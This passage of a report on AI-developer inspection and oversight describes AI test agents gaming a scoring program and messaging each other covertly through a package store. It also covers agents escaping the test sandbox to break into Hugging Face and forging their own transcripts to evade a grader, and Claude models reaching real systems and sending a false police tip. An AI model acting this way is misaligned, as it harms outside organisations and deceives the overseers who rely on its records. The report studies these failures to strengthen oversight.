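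The developer knows about the evaluation in advance, but Article 2(3) can keep it from learning what the evaluators do. It lets the Commission require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access "to the extent necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process". A developer that can't see the questions can't train its model to answer them well or work out which danger worries the Commission. Evaluators with employee-level access could check the logging settings themselves, and they should do so rather than trust the developer to comply.

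Combining this access with ordinary accounts would make both more useful. Outsiders testing a closed model, such as ChatGPT's, usually have no trusted copy to compare it with. The Commission could obtain the weights, test them under conditions of its choosing, and compare the answers with those that covert accounts receive. A match would be good evidence that the Commission's findings apply to the model the public uses.

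Disabling the logs also means the developer has no log of what the evaluators did. If they modify a system and then report dangerous behavior, the developer can't use its own records to check whether the modification caused it. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and receives the documents cited in them. However, its right to see the file doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, which might include the evaluators' notes. Unlogged access is also a security risk, since someone who stole an evaluator's password could copy the weights unnoticed.

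The phrase "to the extent necessary" allows a compromise. The developer could stop recording the evaluators' questions and the model's answers but keep recording when the evaluators connect and how much data leaves its servers. A copy of a large model is far bigger than months of typed questions, so these records could be used to detect most thefts without revealing the tests.

The Commission could also keep the full record itself and give the developer a fingerprint of it every night. After the case, it could disclose the record, and the developer could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had edited it. Article 2 doesn't require this. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement where an AI auditor examines a company's confidential files and keeps its transcript as a signed chain of hashes. If the company changes a file during the audit, the audit stops. The paper also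 explains why companies might want such a transcript, since someone allowed to ask only yes-or-no questions could still extract a secret key one bit at a time.

A dishonest evaluator could also help the company. Most research on manipulated audits assumes that the auditor is honest, but *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who secretly works with the company. Its method compares each auditor's new results with that auditor's earlier ones. If the developer's logging is turned off and one of the Commission's outside experts holds the only record of the tests, nobody else can check the results, so the Commission should receive its own copy as the tests run.

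## What has happened when AI companies were searched or investigated?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The inquiry that followed is probably the best-documented investigation inside a leading AI developer. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Alabama and California issued subpoenas, and California sued in November.

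The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through one particular security flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the test's creators estimate 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program instead. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, left one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

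| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training leave notes in Artifactory and use a flaw in it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team sees some of this |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to agents exchanging messages during a test | On-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI's responders |
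| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | The public |

OpenAI's staff therefore encountered the problem three times before the break-in. After the third time, they took Artifactory offline, saved its storage and blocked the flaws they had found. Tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents built a new message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders responsible for such incidents had not understood what the messages meant. Different employees learned different parts of the incident over two months, which would complicate any legal duty that starts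 when a company "learns" of an incident.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions in the attack from its own records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left on another company's storage service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. A dishonest developer could have deleted its own logs at this point, but not Hugging Face's.

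### What OpenAI saved and what it wiped

On July 20, OpenAI had to stop agents that were active on its network, but the machines they had taken over also held evidence. OpenAI copied the part of Artifactory that contained the main message board, about 20 million files and directories. It disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It also reimaged the compromised machines, which overwrites their disks and destroys any data that hasn't been copied, and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

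OpenAI treated the main model behind the attack more cautiously. By July 23 it had locked down the weights, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model, but it kept the checkpoints in restricted storage. These steps ended the danger and preserved the checkpoints for investigators to study.

Leaving all the evidence in place would have been risky. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Because AI agents can reuse what an earlier attack left behind, copying that material somewhere safe and then deleting the originals is better than leaving it in place.

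The dates also show that preserving short-lived records depended heavily on OpenAI's own response. On July 20, records kept for 15 days would have gone back to July 5 and covered the whole attack. By August 3, when state officials first asked OpenAI to preserve its records, such records would have gone back only to July 19. OpenAI clearly kept some records much longer, because it could still describe what a single agent did on May 8.

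### Six days inside OpenAI

Two of the three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and the agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

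OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a description acceptable to both sides, and they said it hadn't.

They had planned one two-day visit but made three visits because they kept finding that they had too little to work with.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Message board entries available | Share of the agents' message board activity covered |
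|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 280 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30 percent, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Slightly over 90 percent |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the first visit, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, collecting the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the main message board. The researchers learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the planned two days would have left this out.

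To check whether the final set of transcripts was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents look for each one's author. The agents found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages, and a likely author for another six. If the transcripts had covered only 95 percent of messages, a result this good would have occurred about 4 percent of the time. The check is sound because it compares two different records, the messages and the transcripts. But OpenAI supplied both, and an agent that never used the board would appear in neither.

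The researchers could only ask OpenAI for data, not search its systems themselves. Their main leverage seems to have been the right to publish a description of what they hadn't seen. In early August they proposed a wider set of data but offered to go ahead without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI first chose to go ahead without it because gathering the data would take too long. It produced most of the data after the report's second draft described how little the transcripts covered.

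The agreement excluded the questions that matter most for enforcement: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems and how it investigated the incident. The notes in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own network on July 19 fell outside the dates under review. The public account of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report, which the three researchers didn't see before publication and didn't check.

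A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access that American air accident investigators get. That access seems a fair standard for future law, but its absence is a less persuasive reason to dismiss this review, whose investigators increased their coverage from 30 to over 90 percent of the relevant activity in ten days by asking.

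### Agents that falsified their own records

In this case, the AI agents changed the record themselves. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they worked together on ways to fake what the transcripts showed. Work on tamper-evident logs usually focuses on tampering by a dishonest company or a hacker.

By July 11, agents could replace the software that carried out their commands, so that a transcript listed one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found clear signs of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. Every case they found was a small, easily spotted test, but they couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without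 success.

A chain of hashes would not have exposed this, because it cannot reveal that a record was false from the start. A log of what the underlying machine actually ran might have exposed it, if the log was kept where the agents could not reach it.

Other gaps had more ordinary causes. Restarts of the agents' software environments erased the records of 3 to 4 percent of their activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated those times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

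Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The researchers saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis lied, but doubted they would have caught a lie. Another developer's model would have been more independent, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

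### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

The first official demand came 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including its internal review and any staff complaints about testing. They warned that failing to do so could lead to penalties for spoliation. They also asked OpenAI to stop testing of this kind until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter cited only public reports, which suggests that the states had little information of their own.

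A letter like this is a request. It still makes it very hard for OpenAI to argue later that it didn't expect a lawsuit.

On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a binding subpoena to OpenAI. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) forbids OpenAI to destroy relevant documents and requires it to report any loss immediately. For each document that no longer exists, OpenAI must name the person responsible for destroying it and give the date, method and reason. OpenAI has so far kept information of this kind confidential in the dispute over its deleted book datasets. It could claim privilege in response to the subpoena too, but it would have to state its grounds for each document.

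California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own subpoena at the end of September, about 11 weeks after the break-in. The subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

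Bonta sued on November 16, less than seven weeks later. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, that the break-in was foreseeable, and that the company misled the public about safety. His office says the scale of the problem is still unclear because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if OpenAI gave the briefings without answering those questions.

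According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 such incidents public by the time of the suit. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The complaint also alleges that on September 20, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until staff stepped in.

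Bonta says he has begun enforcement before finishing the investigation. This may be sensible, because a lawsuit gives the state discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony under a judge's supervision. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could also end early if the two sides settle. The alerts and staff messages from May to early July are the records most likely to show whether the break-in was foreseeable, and the outside researchers barely examined them.

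The fines may matter less than the discovery. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If 80 incidents counted as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, though the state could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. It also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and wants the company to give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general went further in one respect by asking a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports.

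### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. Nine days later, on July 30, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 items and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online.

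Anthropic had not looked for these incidents earlier, but it could still find them because it had kept the transcripts. A wider search then found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

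Random sampling would very likely have missed the four incidents. If ten of the 481 million transcripts recorded them, an inspector who read a million transcripts chosen at random would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing even one. Someone has to search all the transcripts automatically, and the search finds only what it is designed to find. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models to look for escapes from the test environment.

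On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable. Haiku 4.5 was already on the market, so a search limited to unreleased models would have missed the incident.

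The police had a copy of the tip all along but no reason to think an AI had written it. An outsider's copy helps only if someone can recognize what it is. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only 30 days, it would have deleted the ones that explained the tip before anyone asked for them.

### Surprise searches at X, Meta and Nvidia

European authorities have used criminal and competition law to search the offices of companies that make AI products or chips. On February 3, 2026, French investigators searched X's offices in Paris in a case that had grown to include Grok's sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. Prosecutors announced the search while it was under way.

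X knew about the investigation more than six months before the search, though the date of the search may have been a surprise. Prosecutors had opened the investigation in January 2025, and in July 2025 X publicly refused a French request for access to its recommendation algorithm. Anyone at X who wanted to delete records therefore had time to do so. Records about Grok's images were probably safer, since the European Commission had ordered X to keep them a few weeks before the search.

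Italy's competition authority gave Meta less time to prepare. In late July 2025 it opened a case over Meta's decision to build its AI assistant into WhatsApp, and at about the same time it inspected Meta's Italian offices with help from the finance police. In December, about five months after the inspection, it ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. Such a delay is easier to accept for harm to competitors than for harm to people's safety.

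In September 2023, the French competition authority inspected a company in the graphics card industry without warning, with a judge's permission. The authority didn't name the company, but press reports identified it as Nvidia, whose chips train most leading AI models. The authority had published a study of competition in cloud computing three months earlier, so the industry knew of its interest.

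All three searches took place at national offices of American companies. These offices hold contracts and staff messages, which are useful in a competition case, but they are unlikely to contain a training cluster. Investigators who wanted logs from a cluster would face the same doubts about access to servers abroad as the AI Office does under its new power.

### Dummy servers and delayed chip checks

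Officials have more experience inspecting AI hardware. The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips to China and sends officers abroad to check whether buyers are using exported goods where and how they promised (an "end-use check"). In China, these officers need the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry, which has at times delayed checks for long periods.

Under American policy since October 2022, the Commerce Department can place a company on a list of unverified buyers if a government prevents a check on it for 60 days. Being listed makes exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, the department can move it to a stricter list. The threat gives China a reason to cooperate, but 60 days' notice is enough to move thousands of chips out of a building, or to borrow some and bring them in.

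In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that after the real servers went to China, the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and put serial-number labels on them to deceive Super Micro's auditors and a US export official. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

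If the allegations are right, inspectors who compared labels with a register would have found nothing wrong. Baker's proposal avoids this problem only because his inspectors would also check the chips themselves for tampering. In this case, switching the servers on would have been enough to reveal the replicas. If every server is a replica, one test exposes the fraud, and if only a tenth are, 22 random tests have a 90 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors need electricity and some time for these tests, so they would have to insist on both before they arrive.

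### Which designs have these cases tested?

Of the proposed inspections, hardware counts have been used the most in practice, and the Super Micro case suggests how they can fail when those being inspected have time to prepare. Authorities have also repeatedly searched offices without notice, though under laws unrelated to AI safety.

The review at OpenAI comes closest to Leicht's idea of sending independent evaluators into a developer after an incident. But OpenAI invited the evaluators, decided which dates they could examine and handed over the records itself, so the review did not show how evaluators would fare against a developer that wanted to hide something.

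No inspector in these cases entered a training cluster unannounced, compared a developer's logs with fingerprints filed beforehand, or added up the developer's computing to look for an undeclared training run.
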